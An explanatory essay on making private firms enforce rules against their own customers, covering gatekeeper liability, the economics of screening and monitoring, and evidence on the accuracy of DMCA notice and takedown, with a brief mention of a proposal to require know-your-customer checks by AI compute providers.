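# Deputizing private firms to enforce rules against their own interests, with lessons for AI developers

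## What does it mean to make a private firm enforce the law?

Deputized enforcement is the practice of making private companies police other people's compliance with the law. Banks look for money laundering in their customers' accounts. Websites take down videos that film studios complain about, oil companies audit the contractors who run their offshore rigs, and social networks check what outside developers do with users' data. A deputized firm is a company that the law requires or pressures to detect, stop or report actual or possible violations by others.

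The term "deputizing" comes from legal scholarship. Land, writing about online speech, argues that states have moved from controlling internet platforms to "deputizing" them, with tools that range from legal liability to self-regulation under coercion. An older term is "gatekeeper". In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should hold people liable for misconduct they did not commit but could have prevented. A gatekeeper can prevent misconduct by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs, as an accountant does by refusing to sign off a company's annual report. The two ideas overlap, but a bank that reports a suspicious transfer and lets it go through is doing deputized work without withholding a service.

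### What it resembles

A firm is deputized when the law requires it to police the conduct of others. A factory that filters its own smoke is only obeying the law. Large companies run big compliance departments for this purpose, but, as Van Loo argued in *The New Gatekeepers* (2020), those departments have mostly monitored the company's own conduct. Requiring a firm to have one therefore only makes it regulate itself, as the law always expected. A single business can involve both kinds of duty. Facebook's handling of its users' data is its own conduct until the data reaches an app developer, and from then on the question is how well Facebook watches the developer.

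By "private enforcement", American lawyers usually mean lawsuits. Many statutes let private people sue to enforce public law, sometimes for a share of the penalty. Engstrom, citing earlier work, dates the rise of such regimes to the late 1960s. Unlike a plaintiff, who chooses to sue, a deputized firm has not volunteered and usually has nothing to gain. When a studio complains to a website about a pirated film, the studio is much closer to a plaintiff, and the website, which has to deal with the complaint, is the deputized firm.

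A deputized firm also differs from a contractor because it isn't paid to enforce the rules. A security company that a city hires to patrol a park sets a price for the work, and even a utility that must serve a remote farm gets paid for the electricity. Van Loo stresses that the companies he studied police others without compensation and outside their core product. Every hour of enforcement adds to a deputized firm's costs, so it has a standing reason to spend little on it.

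### The four tasks and the three legal forms

Enforcement consists of four tasks, and a government can assign any combination of them to a private firm. Detecting means finding out that something may be wrong, for example by scanning payments or listening to recorded sales calls. Deciding means judging whether the conduct breaks the rule. Sanctioning means responding to the violation by removing the file, closing the account or ending the contract. Reporting means telling the authorities and leaving the rest to them.

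The mix of duties matters because mistakes have different consequences. A mistaken report exposes a lawful customer's affairs to an investigator, who may then drop the matter. A mistaken sanction cuts off the customer's service immediately, often with no court involved. A duty to detect also requires a firm to learn what happens in its own systems, whereas a firm that only has to sanction on request can stay quite ignorant of it.

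The duty takes three legal forms. One is a direct mandate, in which the law names the task and punishes the firm for failing at it. A Food and Drug Administration rule, for instance, requires every drug company to have a quality control unit that approves or rejects drugs other companies make for it under contract. Regulators can also order a single company to take on such a task after something has gone wrong, and Van Loo notes that that company's competitors tend to adjust too.

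A safe harbor protects a firm from liability only while the firm meets set conditions. Failing to meet them is not itself an offense. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* says that an online service never has to comply with a copyright takedown notice, but that complying is how it limits its liability. A safe harbor therefore gives a firm only as much reason to act as the liability it would otherwise face. The Supreme Court made a related point in March 2026, in a case about the internet provider Cox. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Court treated the copyright safe harbors as a defense to liability that creates none of its own.

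Liability for others' wrongs makes a firm pay for what somebody else did and leaves the firm to work out how to prevent a repeat. A drug company that is liable for its ingredient supplier's violations may well start inspecting the supplier, though no rule requires it to. In copyright law, a company is vicariously liable if it profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even if it didn't know about the infringement. Courts have applied this rule to the owners of entertainment venues where performers infringed copyright in music.

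Other versions use a knowledge standard, under which the firm is liable only if it knew of the violation or had strong reason to know. Knowledge can be defined broadly. A 2018 court settlement over air pollution at a Texas plant, for example, treats Exxon as knowing everything its contractors "knew or should have known." Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, finds that large companies are liable for failing to police third parties in environmental, employment, consumer protection and discrimination law, and disputes the common belief that a firm can escape this sort of liability by outsourcing the risky work.

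### Why governments do it

An agency that wanted to police every app developer or call center directly would first have to find them, but the large company they work with already knows who they are. It holds records, deals with them regularly and understands much of what they do, so it can often spot trouble more cheaply than an inspector starting with no knowledge of the business. It also controls something they need, such as access to Facebook's users or a big bank's business, and losing that can ruin a small firm.

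Van Loo's figures, which date from roughly 2016 to 2019, also show a wide gap in headcount between firms and their regulators. Goldman Sachs had about 950 compliance staff in 2016, while the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US agency that protects customers of financial companies, had 416 people to examine Goldman and many other large banks. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Facebook's main regulator, had 1,100 employees in total at a time when Facebook was hiring compliance reviewers by the thousand. These figures show how much firms could do for the state, but they are little evidence of how much firms actually do, since most of Goldman's compliance staff presumably monitor Goldman itself.

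Some of the reasons for deputizing firms are less flattering. Industry lobbying can keep an agency's budget so small that, Van Loo argues, smaller companies might realistically get no direct oversight without a deputized firm. Governments may also want companies to do what the constitution stops officials from doing. *Who Do You Sue*, an essay by a former associate general counsel for Google, argues that a state can get around constitutional limits by having platforms censor online speech for it.

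When Van Loo wrote, there was little evidence that making private firms enforce the law works better than public inspection. He concedes that the largest firms are untested as outside regulators. By contrast, one study he cites found that more frequent inspections by the Environmental Protection Agency lowered factory pollution by about three percent.

### The enforcer-firm

Van Loo calls a large company in this role an enforcer-firm. Regulators require it to do much of what a regulator does. It writes rules by putting compliance clauses and inspection rights into its contracts, then checks on its business partners and pressures or drops those that break the law. Two of his cases didn't quite follow this pattern.

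In 2012 the FTC concluded that Facebook had deceived its users about the privacy of their information. The resulting order required Facebook to make its service providers agree by contract to protect the data they got from it, but left the details vague. Facebook reported that it might send providers a questionnaire and follow up with a security audit, depending on the answers or the kind of data involved. The program looked extensive on paper, but Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, still gained access to the data of millions of users. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told Congress in 2018 that the company had relied on developers' assurances and had learned that "we cannot just take developers' word for it."

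The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was stricter with banks. Capital One used an outside call center to sell payment protection products to cardholders with low credit scores, and gave it a script. The salespeople often strayed from the script, and some described the products as free. Customers paid about $140 million for the products over two years. The bureau faulted the bank's oversight, not the script, and in 2012 Capital One paid $25 million in penalties, which the settlement barred it from recovering from any third party. Citibank took more care and reviewed recordings of its telemarketers' calls. The telemarketing firm knew which calls Citibank would review and used a misleading sales script on the others. In 2015 the bureau ordered Citibank to pay $35 million.

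The difference lies in what the regulator measured. A firm that has to show it has a compliance program will build one, but the program may do little to enforce the rules. In one FTC lawsuit, emails revealed that a company's representative had sent a telemarketer written reprimands and then reassured him that they were there "so nobody can say that I never told them lol." Paperwork is less likely to satisfy a regulator that penalizes bad outcomes, though Citibank's experience suggests that a determined partner can evade even fairly serious monitoring.

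Van Loo is cautiously hopeful about enforcer-firms, but he warns that a poorly designed one would create a large area of "unaccountable authority," and he wants a public agency watching it. Statutes open a federal agency's procedures and records to the public, and people can challenge much of what it does in court. A company that drops a supplier for breaking rules the company wrote itself faces almost none of this scrutiny. Courts have consistently declined to treat private companies as arms of the state, even when they run electric utilities or nursing homes. A dominant company could also write its rules to keep smaller rivals out. Kristin Hickman, who reviewed the article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, also noted that there is little evidence on effectiveness and that courts have few ways to step in.

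### When the violator pays the bills

Van Loo's hopes for private enforcement depend a good deal on who pays whom. His enforcer-firm is usually the client. Citibank pays the call center, so the call center has to accept Citibank's checks. He contrasts this with an outside auditor, who is paid by the company being audited and knows that an unhappy company can hire another auditor.

Much deputized enforcement runs against the firm's interests because the violator is often a paying customer. A bank earns money from the depositor whose transfers look suspicious, and an internet provider earns money from the subscriber who downloads music illegally. A firm that enforces the rule against such customers loses revenue, possibly to a competitor.

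The litigation against Cox gives a rare look at how a private firm enforces the law. In *Internet Access Providers Can Be Contributorily Liable for Subscribers' Infringements*, Goldman quotes an appeals court's account of how Cox handled 163,148 infringement notices. During the period at issue, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for violating its acceptable use policy, which bans copyright infringement among other things, and more than 600,000 for not paying their bills. Cox was clearly able to disconnect subscribers, though the comparison is a bit unfair because an unpaid bill is easy to prove and an infringement notice is only an accusation.

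Left to this incentive, a firm will under-enforce, letting through violations it could have stopped at reasonable cost. A legal threat pushes the other way and can go too far. If one missed violation might bring a huge penalty, and a lawful customer is worth a few dollars a month, the firm's safest course is to turn away anyone who looks doubtful and remove whatever draws a complaint. This is over-enforcement, and it harms people who did nothing wrong. A firm can do both at once, going easy on its most valuable customers while refusing marginal ones.

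### Copyright, banking and data protection

In American copyright law, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 offers platforms a safe harbor from liability for their users' infringement if they follow a notice-and-takedown procedure. The platform's task is to sanction, by removing material after a valid complaint and closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Copyright owners do most of the detecting because the platform has no duty to monitor, as the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* points out.

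Banks are under a direct mandate, and the Federal Reserve's *Bank Secrecy Act* lists both civil and criminal penalties in the underlying law. Banks mainly detect and report. They run know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is and what the account is for, and they file suspicious activity reports (SARs). The statute in the FFIEC's *Title 31 Money and Finance* prohibits them from disclosing these reports to the customer.

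Data protection law, as the FTC applied it to Facebook, is also a direct mandate, though the FTC imposed it by order on a single company. Facebook must detect misuse by business partners, decide whether they have broken the terms and sanction those that have. Here, the partners depend on Facebook for access to its users.

*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal to extend the banking model to AI. Compute providers, which rent out the chips and data centers used to train and run AI models, would have to carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The theory is that access to cloud computing is a chokepoint, much as access to a bank is for money launderers.

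## When does it pay a firm to enforce a rule against its own customers?

A company that could shut out a wrongdoer may not do so, and making it liable may not help. Kraakman thought gatekeeping would probably have to meet four conditions to succeed.

The state needs a firm to act as gatekeeper only when the misconduct is serious and punishing the wrongdoers directly would not deter it. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani, 2002) describes students who used their universities' networks to swap copyrighted songs through Napster, an early file-sharing service. Record companies struggled to identify them, and students rarely have the money to pay damages.

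Private incentives to stop the misconduct also have to be missing or too weak. A shop watches for shoplifters even when no law requires it to, because the stolen goods are its own. A university has no such incentive to stop a student from copying a song, because it loses nothing when that happens.

The gatekeeper must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, even when wrongdoers want to continue and could take their business to another firm. If a university blocks Napster but its students can easily sign up with a commercial internet provider, the block only moves the copying elsewhere.

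Finally, legal rules must be able to get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost. Hamdani thinks this is the hard part for internet companies. Any web host can delete a file, but it often can't tell whether the file is legal.

It is hard to show in advance that a case meets conditions like these. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) argues that gatekeeper liability makes sense only where adding it to the liability of wrongdoers and their companies deters misconduct at lower cost than the alternatives. Policy makers wary of new liability will rarely find the case for it convincing. Even when the case is good, how hard to push the firm depends on the firm's own costs and revenues.

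### The arithmetic of screening

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to screen its new customers. By turning away violators, it avoids penalties for what they would have done. In return it pays for the checks and loses the profit on everyone it turns away, guilty or innocent. Averaged over all customers, screening pays when

q·d·p·L > c + q·d·m + (1 − q)·f·m

On the left, q is the share of customers who violate the rule, d is the share of violators the check catches, p is the chance the authorities punish the firm for a violator it let in, and L is the penalty. On the right, c is the cost of one check, m is the profit margin on one customer, and f is the share of innocent customers the check wrongly flags.

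Suppose one in a thousand of a firm's customers is a violator, and the firm's check catches 80% of violators but also flags 2% of innocent customers. Each check costs $50, each customer is worth $2,000 in profit, and the penalty is $10 million. Screening costs about $92 per customer: $50 for the check, $1.60 in lost profit from violators and $40 in lost profit from innocent customers.

If the firm has a 5% chance of punishment for each violator it lets in, screening saves it $400 per customer, so it screens. If the chance is 0.5%, screening saves only $40, so it doesn't. The firm breaks even at about 1.1%. At 0.5%, it wouldn't act on the results even if somebody else paid for the checks, because the lost profit alone is nearly $42, more than the $40 saved. A government subsidy for this firm's screening tools would therefore be wasted.

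A legislature might offset a low chance of punishment with a bigger fine. In this example, the fine would have to rise from $10 million to about $23 million, which works only if the firm can pay that much. *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) cites a study of organizations convicted in federal courts from 1984 to 1990, 35.7% of which lacked the money to compensate for the harm they had done. The government could instead catch more of the violators that firms let in, but that is difficult if it turned to private firms because it had trouble finding violators itself.

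Whether screening pays also depends on how much the customer is worth. With a 5% chance of punishment and the same error rate, screening stops paying once a customer is worth more than about $17,000. So a firm can be strict with small accounts and lenient with large ones without anyone in it deciding to be corrupt.

The formula doesn't account for where a rejected violator goes next. The firm avoids the penalty whether that person gives up or goes to a competitor, so it can have a strong reason to screen customers even when screening prevents no misconduct. The formula also treats the firm as one decision-maker who bears the penalty, when the person approving a customer may be a sales manager on commission. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026), an economic analysis of corporate crime, finds that managers' pay contracts often undermine enforcement, including enforcement aimed at the managers themselves.

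### Why innocent customers lose out

If the firm has some reason to doubt a particular customer, keeping that customer earns it m but exposes it to an expected penalty of p·L times the chance that the customer is guilty. The firm does better to refuse anyone whose chance of guilt exceeds m/(p·L). With a 5% chance of punishment, that threshold is $2,000 divided by $500,000, or 0.4%. Among customers at the threshold, 249 of every 250 are innocent.

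The screening program has the same problem. Out of 100,000 customers, it flags 80 violators and almost 2,000 innocent people, and the firm is better off refusing them all than keeping them all. A second review that made no mistakes would save about $1,900 in profit per flagged case. If customers were worth $20 each instead of $2,000, it would save only about $19, too little to pay for much of an investigator's time. Firms will therefore probably automate decisions about customers who bring in little money and rarely review them.

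When a firm decides whether to refuse a customer, it counts its own lost profit but not what an innocent customer loses. Suppose being refused costs an innocent customer $10,000, and the expected penalty of $500,000 equals the harm a violator does. A firm that counted everyone's losses would refuse only customers with a chance of guilt above roughly 2.4%, but this firm refuses everyone above 0.4%. A firm whose only duty is to report suspicious customers has even less reason to avoid reporting innocent ones, since it can keep their accounts.

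Hamdani made this argument about internet companies using the example of a website owner who posts photographs worth 200 each. One in ten infringes somebody's copyright, and each infringement does 1,000 of harm and carries a penalty of the same amount. The owner can choose between two filters that each cost 20 per photograph. Filter A catches 50% of the infringing photographs and removes no legal ones. Filter B catches 60% but also removes 10% of the legal ones.

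An owner who runs the site on her own computers and pays the penalties herself chooses filter A because her expected gain is 120 per photograph, against 110 with filter B and 100 with no filter. If the law instead puts the penalty on a hosting company that earns a fixed fee, the company compares only its costs. Filter A costs it 70 per photograph, including penalties, and filter B costs it 60. It therefore picks B, which removes nine legal photographs for every extra infringing one. The company removes too much even though the penalty equals the harm, as textbook economics recommends.

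In principle, the owner could contract to pay the host to use the less strict filter A, which costs the host 10 more and gains her 20. But she can't easily see which filter it uses or prove it in court, and a host that promised lax monitoring would have trouble defending itself in a copyright suit. Competition helps less than one might hope, because people choose internet services mostly on price and quality. Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, blocked some outgoing messages under an anti-spam policy for several months before its users learned that the failures were deliberate.

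None of this is an argument for immunity. A provider with no liability has p·L equal to zero, so in the formula above it never screens. Hamdani assumes that internet companies should face some liability and asks what kind. In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, Lichtman and Posner (2004) questioned the near-immunity that American providers had for their part in spreading worms and viruses.

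### When looking is dangerous

So far the chance of punishment has stayed the same whether or not the firm screens. Arlen and Kraakman showed what can go wrong when screening changes that chance. They were writing about companies' liability for their employees' wrongdoing. American law has traditionally made this liability strict, meaning that the company is liable however careful it was.

Arlen and Kraakman separate preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures, such as locking up the painkillers in a drug warehouse, make misconduct harder. Strict liability encourages them, because a company that pays for all the harm will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it avoids. Policing measures, such as recording brokers' phone calls, raise the chance that misconduct comes to light. They deter some employees, but they also create evidence of the misconduct they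 don't deter, which can reach the government. Prosecutors can subpoena company records, which American companies can't withhold by invoking the right against self-incrimination, and under some statutes the government pays informants.

In their numerical example, five employees break the law if the company doesn't monitor, and the government has a one in five chance of catching each. If the company monitors, only three break the law, but the chance of catching each rises to one in two. If the fine is F, the company expects to pay F without monitoring and 1.5F with it, plus the cost of monitoring. The company therefore won't monitor at any level of fine, and a larger fine makes monitoring less attractive.

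If the threat of monitoring is what deters employees, and they can't see whether monitoring happens, the company can announce a program and save the expense of running it. Employees who work this out will ignore the announcement.

Much of this also applies to customers. A firm can close a customer's account, as it can fire an employee, but the records stay in its files. In the invented firm, screening stops paying if those records raise the chance of punishment for the violators it misses from 5% to just over 20%. A file showing that staff flagged a customer, asked a few questions and then approved the account could easily do that. As with employees, a firm may also announce strict rules without enforcing them, since publishing terms of service costs much less than applying them.

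### Rules that make a firm look

The table applies several liability rules to Arlen and Kraakman's example. It keeps their probabilities but uses invented dollar amounts of $1 million for the harm from each wrong and $500,000 for the cost of monitoring.

| Rule | Expected cost without monitoring | Expected cost with monitoring | Does the firm monitor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, fixed fine of $2 million | $2 million | $3.5 million | No |
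| Strict liability, fine of $5 million, no use of the firm's own findings against it | $5 million | $3.5 million | Yes, if it trusts the promise |
| Strict liability, fine equal to harm divided by the chance of detection | $5 million | $3.5 million | Yes |
| Duty to monitor, fine of $2 million only for firms that fail in it | $2 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Composite rule, fine of $5 million, cut to $2 million for firms that monitor and report | $5 million | $3.5 million | Yes |
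| Knowledge standard | $0 | $0.5 million | No |

Arlen and Kraakman doubt that any firm would trust prosecutors enough to hand over evidence of a crime in exchange for a promise not to use it against the firm. Many American states instead made companies' internal environmental audits privileged, which keeps them out of court altogether. But the privilege also protects guilty employees, which removes much of the benefit of auditing.

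Lowering the fine as the chance of detection rises works better. A firm that makes itself easier to catch then pays less each time it is caught, so looking for wrongdoing no longer raises its expected fines. But once it finds wrongdoing, it may still keep quiet, because reporting brings a certain fine of $2 million, while the expected fine for silence can be only about $1 million.

Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a composite rule in most cases, with a heavy fine for firms that failed to monitor, investigate or report and a lighter one for firms that did all three. A firm that stays silent now risks the full $5 million. With these numbers, a firm that finds wrongdoing will report it if it thinks the government has more than a 40% chance of finding out anyway. If the chance is lower, the heavy fine has to be larger. The drawback is that a court has to judge whether the firm monitored well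 enough.

A reduced fine must still be large enough to deter misconduct. The federal sentencing guidelines for companies, adopted in 1991, reduced penalties for firms with compliance programs, but Arlen and Kraakman thought the design was flawed. *Profitable Misconduct*, a newer paper, argues that where deterrence is weak and misconduct is profitable, discounts for self-reporting or for having a compliance program can increase the harm by making misconduct still more profitable. The composite rule in the table avoids this only because even the reduced fine, multiplied by the chance of detection, equals the harm.

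It is less clear that a deputized firm should pay that reduced fine at all. Arlen and Kraakman keep it because employees' crimes are a cost of the company's business, and a company that doesn't bear this cost will produce too much. Hamdani argues that an internet provider shouldn't pay for customers' wrongs that it couldn't have prevented, since nobody wants it to offer less internet access. If that is right, a plain duty to monitor is a better rule for customers' wrongs than the composite rule. Such a duty also gives a firm less reason to refuse every doubtful customer, because a firm that has done the required checks gains nothing by going further.

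A regulator or a court still has to decide which checks to require. A regulator can write them down, as with alcohol sales, where a shop may have to pay a penalty for not checking identification even if the buyer is an adult. Written rules give firms certainty but go out of date. Courts can judge each case by current technology, but a firm that can't predict the ruling will check too much to be safe. Arlen and Kraakman point out that even a badly drafted duty produces some monitoring, while strict liability may produce none.

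A knowledge standard mostly keeps firms from acting against innocent customers, since a firm that isn't liable for what it doesn't know has no reason to remove things on a hunch. But it also lets a firm avoid liability by not looking for violations. Hamdani would use a knowledge standard only with a separate duty to monitor. In the table, the firm under a knowledge standard saves $500,000 by not looking, and all five wrongs go ahead.

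Smaller penalties reduce over-enforcement only if the firm loses something whenever it removes lawful material. Hamdani's fixed-fee host loses nothing, so even a tiny penalty gives it a reason to delete anything suspicious, at least until customers start to leave. If the host instead took 10% of the site's revenue, cutting the penalty from 1,000 to just under 200 would lead it to choose the accurate filter. Auction sites, for example, take a percentage of each sale. Hamdani also suggests requiring hosts to tell customers immediately when they remove something, so that a customer who knows the material is legal can say so.

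In *Beyond Liability*, Cunningham proposes relying less on threats and more on rewards for the gatekeepers of capital markets, because he argues that the emphasis on liability discourages them from agreeing to look for fraud. Arlen and Kraakman had considered and rejected rewards for companies that police their own employees. The government would have to pay every company, including those where nothing went wrong, and a company could encourage misconduct in order to collect for reporting it. The second worry seems to apply to customers too, since a firm that earned a bounty for each violator it reported would have a reason to let violators sign up.

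### Reputation and customer demand

Some firms enforce rules without any legal threat. A scandal can cost a company customers, which in effect adds to the penalty L, and journalists can uncover things that regulators miss, which raises the chance p. These motives are strongest when the victims are the firm's own customers. A buyer who gets a fake watch from an auction site may not come back, but a film studio whose work circulates on a network isn't a customer and has no business to take away.

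Even a strong market penalty has the same defect as strict liability. Arlen and Kraakman observe that the market punishes a company for misconduct that becomes public, however hard the company worked to find it. A firm that looks for misconduct and publishes what it finds may do worse than a competitor that never looked. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that reputational penalties should generally be combined with a legal duty to monitor.

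Customers may also prefer a firm that doesn't enforce much. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (Eckstein and Shapira, 2024) argues that market discipline fails when a gatekeeper's customers don't want it to be strict. Van Loo is more hopeful about large companies that sell directly to the public, which may respond to public concern more than auditors do. A firm can also lose customers by being too lax. An internet provider known for asking no questions attracts people with something to hide, and its honest customers leave as its legal costs and fees rise.

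These motives are hard to tell apart in practice. eBay was checking its auctions for pirated goods by early 2001, perhaps to keep buyers happy and perhaps because nobody yet knew how courts would treat auction sites. The universities are a clearer case, and publicity discouraged enforcement there. After the rock group Metallica sued Yale over Napster in April 2000, Yale quickly blocked the service, and a survey that year found that 34% of fifty universities had done the same. Once the press began covering the issue, universities started refusing the music industry's requests to block Napster, citing censorship and academic freedom.

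## Does notice and takedown remove the right material?

Hamdani's web host deletes lawful photographs because it loses nothing by deleting them. Real American hosts have been in much the same position since section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) set up notice and takedown in 1998. Researchers have since learned a lot about how accurate the procedure is, but much less about whether it reduces piracy.

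### One disputed video

Suppose a guitar teacher uploads a lesson to a video site and plays 20 seconds of a hit record to explain a chord change. An agent for the record label finds the lesson and wants it removed. The teacher may have a good defense under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying for purposes such as teaching and criticism, but only a court could say for certain.

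The agent sends the site a notice. The statute, published on GovInfo, requires the notice to identify the song and the video, give contact details and carry a signature. The agent must also state that the notice is accurate and that the agent believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized. The penalty of perjury applies only to the agent's statement that it has authority to act for the copyright owner.

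To keep its safe harbor, the site must now remove the video "expeditiously". The statute sets no specific deadline, and the U.S. Copyright Office expects large services to act faster than small ones. The site must also promptly tell the teacher, who can accept the removal or send a counter-notice. In a counter-notice, the teacher must give a name, address and telephone number, accept the jurisdiction of a federal court, and declare under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. Unlike the agent, the teacher therefore risks perjury over the merits of the dispute.

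The site forwards the counter-notice to the agent and must put the video back between 10 and 14 business days later, unless the label has sued the teacher by then. A teacher who replies within the hour still loses the video for about two weeks.

Anyone who knowingly makes a materially false claim in a notice owes damages to the people it harms. The word "knowingly" protects careless senders. In *Lenz v. Universal*, a federal appeals court ruled that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice, but it judged senders only by what they actually believed. Damages cover only proven losses, and someone whose free guitar lesson is taken down may not have any.

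The site could lose much more by leaving the lesson up. If it loses its safe harbor, statutory damages can reach $150,000 for each infringed work. If it removes the lesson in good faith and follows the procedure, it owes the teacher nothing, even if a court later finds the lesson lawful. The site doesn't have to monitor uploads, but it must act when it learns that a video infringes or knows facts that make the infringement obvious. Loren (2011) argued that these rules lead services to comply with notices automatically, which copyright owners can exploit to silence their critics.

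### What services do with a notice

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) draws on surveys and interviews with 29 online services and interviews with six major senders of notices. Most of the services received few notices and had staff read them. Nine got fewer than 100 a year. A smaller group received tens of thousands or millions, mostly from automated systems, and processed them with little human review. Some services did more than the law requires, for example by filtering uploads or letting trusted copyright owners delete material directly.

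Most services told the researchers that they removed material even when they doubted the claim. Four had a removal rate of 100%. One service, which had a review board for borderline notices, described each refusal as "betting the company".

In 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76% of the 21 takedown requests it received, and Reddit rejected 62% of 176. By contrast, Google removed 97.5% of the search results that people complained about, according to *The Rise of the Robo Notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015), and most companies that received large volumes of automated notices removed an even higher share.

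The services most willing to refuse takedown notices had manageable numbers of them and loyal communities of users. This fits Hamdani's argument that a host takes more care when it loses something by deleting lawful material. But staff also said they felt obliged to protect their users' freedom of expression, and Urban and colleagues thought this obligation mattered more to the staff than the commercial reasons.

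The interviews included no notorious piracy sites and none of the people whose material the services had removed. Most participants insisted on confidentiality, so other researchers can't check their answers. Services also have an interest in complaining about bad notices, although many admitted to removing material in doubtful cases, which makes them look bad.

### A sample from 108 million requests

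To measure accuracy, Urban and colleagues used Lumen, an archive to which Google and a few other companies send copies of the notices they receive. Between May and October 2013, Lumen collected 288,675 notices containing 108,331,663 requests, each typically about a single link. The researchers and a team of law students examined a random sample of 1,826 requests by hand, comparing the work named in each request with the material at the link.

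Nearly all the requests in the archive concerned Google's web search. Agents sent 92% of the requests in the sample, mainly for the music, pornography and film industries. Over two-thirds of the sampled requests targeted sites for finding or sharing files. These should be easy cases, since much of what such sites offer is pirated.

Even so, 4.2% of the requests targeted the wrong material. A complaint on behalf of the singer Usher pointed to a film called *The House of Usher*. HBO's agent, trying to protect the series *Girls*, reported an episode of *New Girl*. The same agent listed the 280th page of search results for "real estate agent" as the location of copies of the talk show *Real Time with Bill Maher*. At that rate, the whole archive would contain about 4.5 million mistaken requests, with a range of roughly 2 million to 7 million because the sample is small.

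A much larger share of requests, 28.4%, raised some question about their validity. The most common problem, in 10.6% of requests, was a link to a page listing many files, so Google had to guess which one the sender meant. In 4.6%, the sender hadn't properly identified the copyrighted work. Another 7.3% targeted material that might be fair use, such as remixes, and 2.3% seemed to be about something other than copyright.

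The true rates could be higher. In 26% of cases the reviewers couldn't examine the material because it had already disappeared, and they assumed these requests were valid unless something else suggested otherwise. Google also withheld some of the notices it had rejected from the archive.

In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, a much higher share, 70.2%, raised questions. One woman, whom the researchers call Ella Miller, had sent more than half of them. She was in a dispute over modeling photographs of herself, and most of her requests targeted written posts that she considered defamatory or threatening, though copyright law doesn't cover defamation or threats. Without her requests, the share was still 36.8%.

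Most of the other senders to image search were individuals and small businesses, who tended to complain about blogs, personal websites and social media. Mistakes about these sites probably do more harm than mistakes about a file-sharing site, because the material is more likely to be somebody's own speech. *Takedown in two worlds* (Urban, Schofield and Karaganis, 2017), a peer-reviewed version of the research, puts the share of questionable requests at 31% for web search and 70% for image search. The automated senders mostly failed to identify works properly, while the individuals more often had a weak legal claim.

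### How much of it was lawful?

*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a Nova Southeastern University blog post hostile to the research, objects that the data mostly describe Google, which Urban and colleagues acknowledge. Google received 99.4% of the notices, and the archive doesn't include YouTube, so the study gives no error rate for a video site like the guitar teacher's. Google also helped fund the work, though the researchers state that neither funder directed it or saw the results before publication.

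A more serious objection is that a questionable request isn't necessarily wrong. The blog post criticizes the study for lumping clerical errors together with abuse and for treating remixes and cover songs as possible fair uses when many of them need a license. Urban and colleagues didn't attempt a full fair use analysis, and they present the 28.4% as requests that would benefit from human review. A request that links to a page of pirated albums is defective, but removing the link is unlikely to suppress lawful speech. Even a request that identifies the wrong item can lead to the removal of a pirated copy. Paramount's agent, for instance, named *An Officer and a Gentleman* but pointed to a copy of *Anchorman*, another Paramount film.

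Neither figure therefore gives the share of removals that hit lawful material. For web search, that share could be well below 4%.

Another question in the blog post is how nearly 30% of requests can be doubtful when Google grants about 97% of them. Both figures can be true if Google grants doubtful requests. If Google granted the sampled requests at its average rate of 97.5%, and every request it refused was questionable, it would still have granted about nine in ten of the questionable ones. The main protection against mistakes is therefore the sender's care, and senders have little to lose by making mistakes.

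Researchers who send test complaints don't have to classify the material, because they already know it is lawful. Ahlert and colleagues ran such a test in 2004 by creating web pages with non-infringing content and asking the hosts to remove them. The hosts did so in nearly all cases, according to a review of the research by Erickson and Kretschmer. Tests like this show what happens to a false complaint but not how common false complaints are. They may also make hosts look worse than they are, since a host has little reason to defend a new page that nobody reads.

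Erickson and Kretschmer also followed 1,839 music video parodies uploaded in 2012. Within four years 40.8% had disappeared, and copyright notices accounted for some of the losses. Many of the parodies should have qualified for an exception to copyright, but no court ruled on them, so the study can't establish how many removals were mistakes.

### Why counter-notices are rare

Urban and colleagues found few of the complaints one might expect from users if services remove too much. Only one of the services and senders they interviewed received more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Many received none, including some large services that handled thousands of notices.

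Part of the explanation is that the right to object is narrow. A search engine doesn't have to tell a website's owner that it has removed a link, so the owners of the sites in the 108 million requests may never have known. A hosting site does tell users when it removes their videos, but objecting is rarely worth the risk. Suppose the guitar lesson earns $300 a year, and the teacher sees a 1% chance that a counter-notice will lead to a lawsuit costing $50,000 to defend. The expected cost of objecting is $500, so the teacher is better off leaving the lesson offline, even if it is almost certainly lawful.

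Filing a counter-notice also gives the accuser the user's name and address. One service described cases of allegedly abusive ex-husbands who filed copyright complaints about their ex-wives' pictures to find out where the women lived. The wait of 10 to 14 business days before material is restored makes a counter-notice nearly useless for anything urgent. In October 2008, YouTube took down several advertisements from John McCain's presidential campaign, and the wait would have used up much of the time left before the election.

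People with little to fear from an American court can object to takedowns more easily. One sender, which sent Google nearly 9,000 notices over two years, reported seven counter-notices in that time. Two concerned the sender's own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites that knew the sender wouldn't sue them there.

The hostile blog post argues instead that many users don't file counter-notices because they are in the wrong and because posting the file again is easier. This is surely true of some users. Urban and colleagues interviewed no users who had lost material, so their study can't show how many stay silent because they are guilty and how many because they are afraid. Either way, the small number of counter-notices is poor evidence that takedowns remove the right material.

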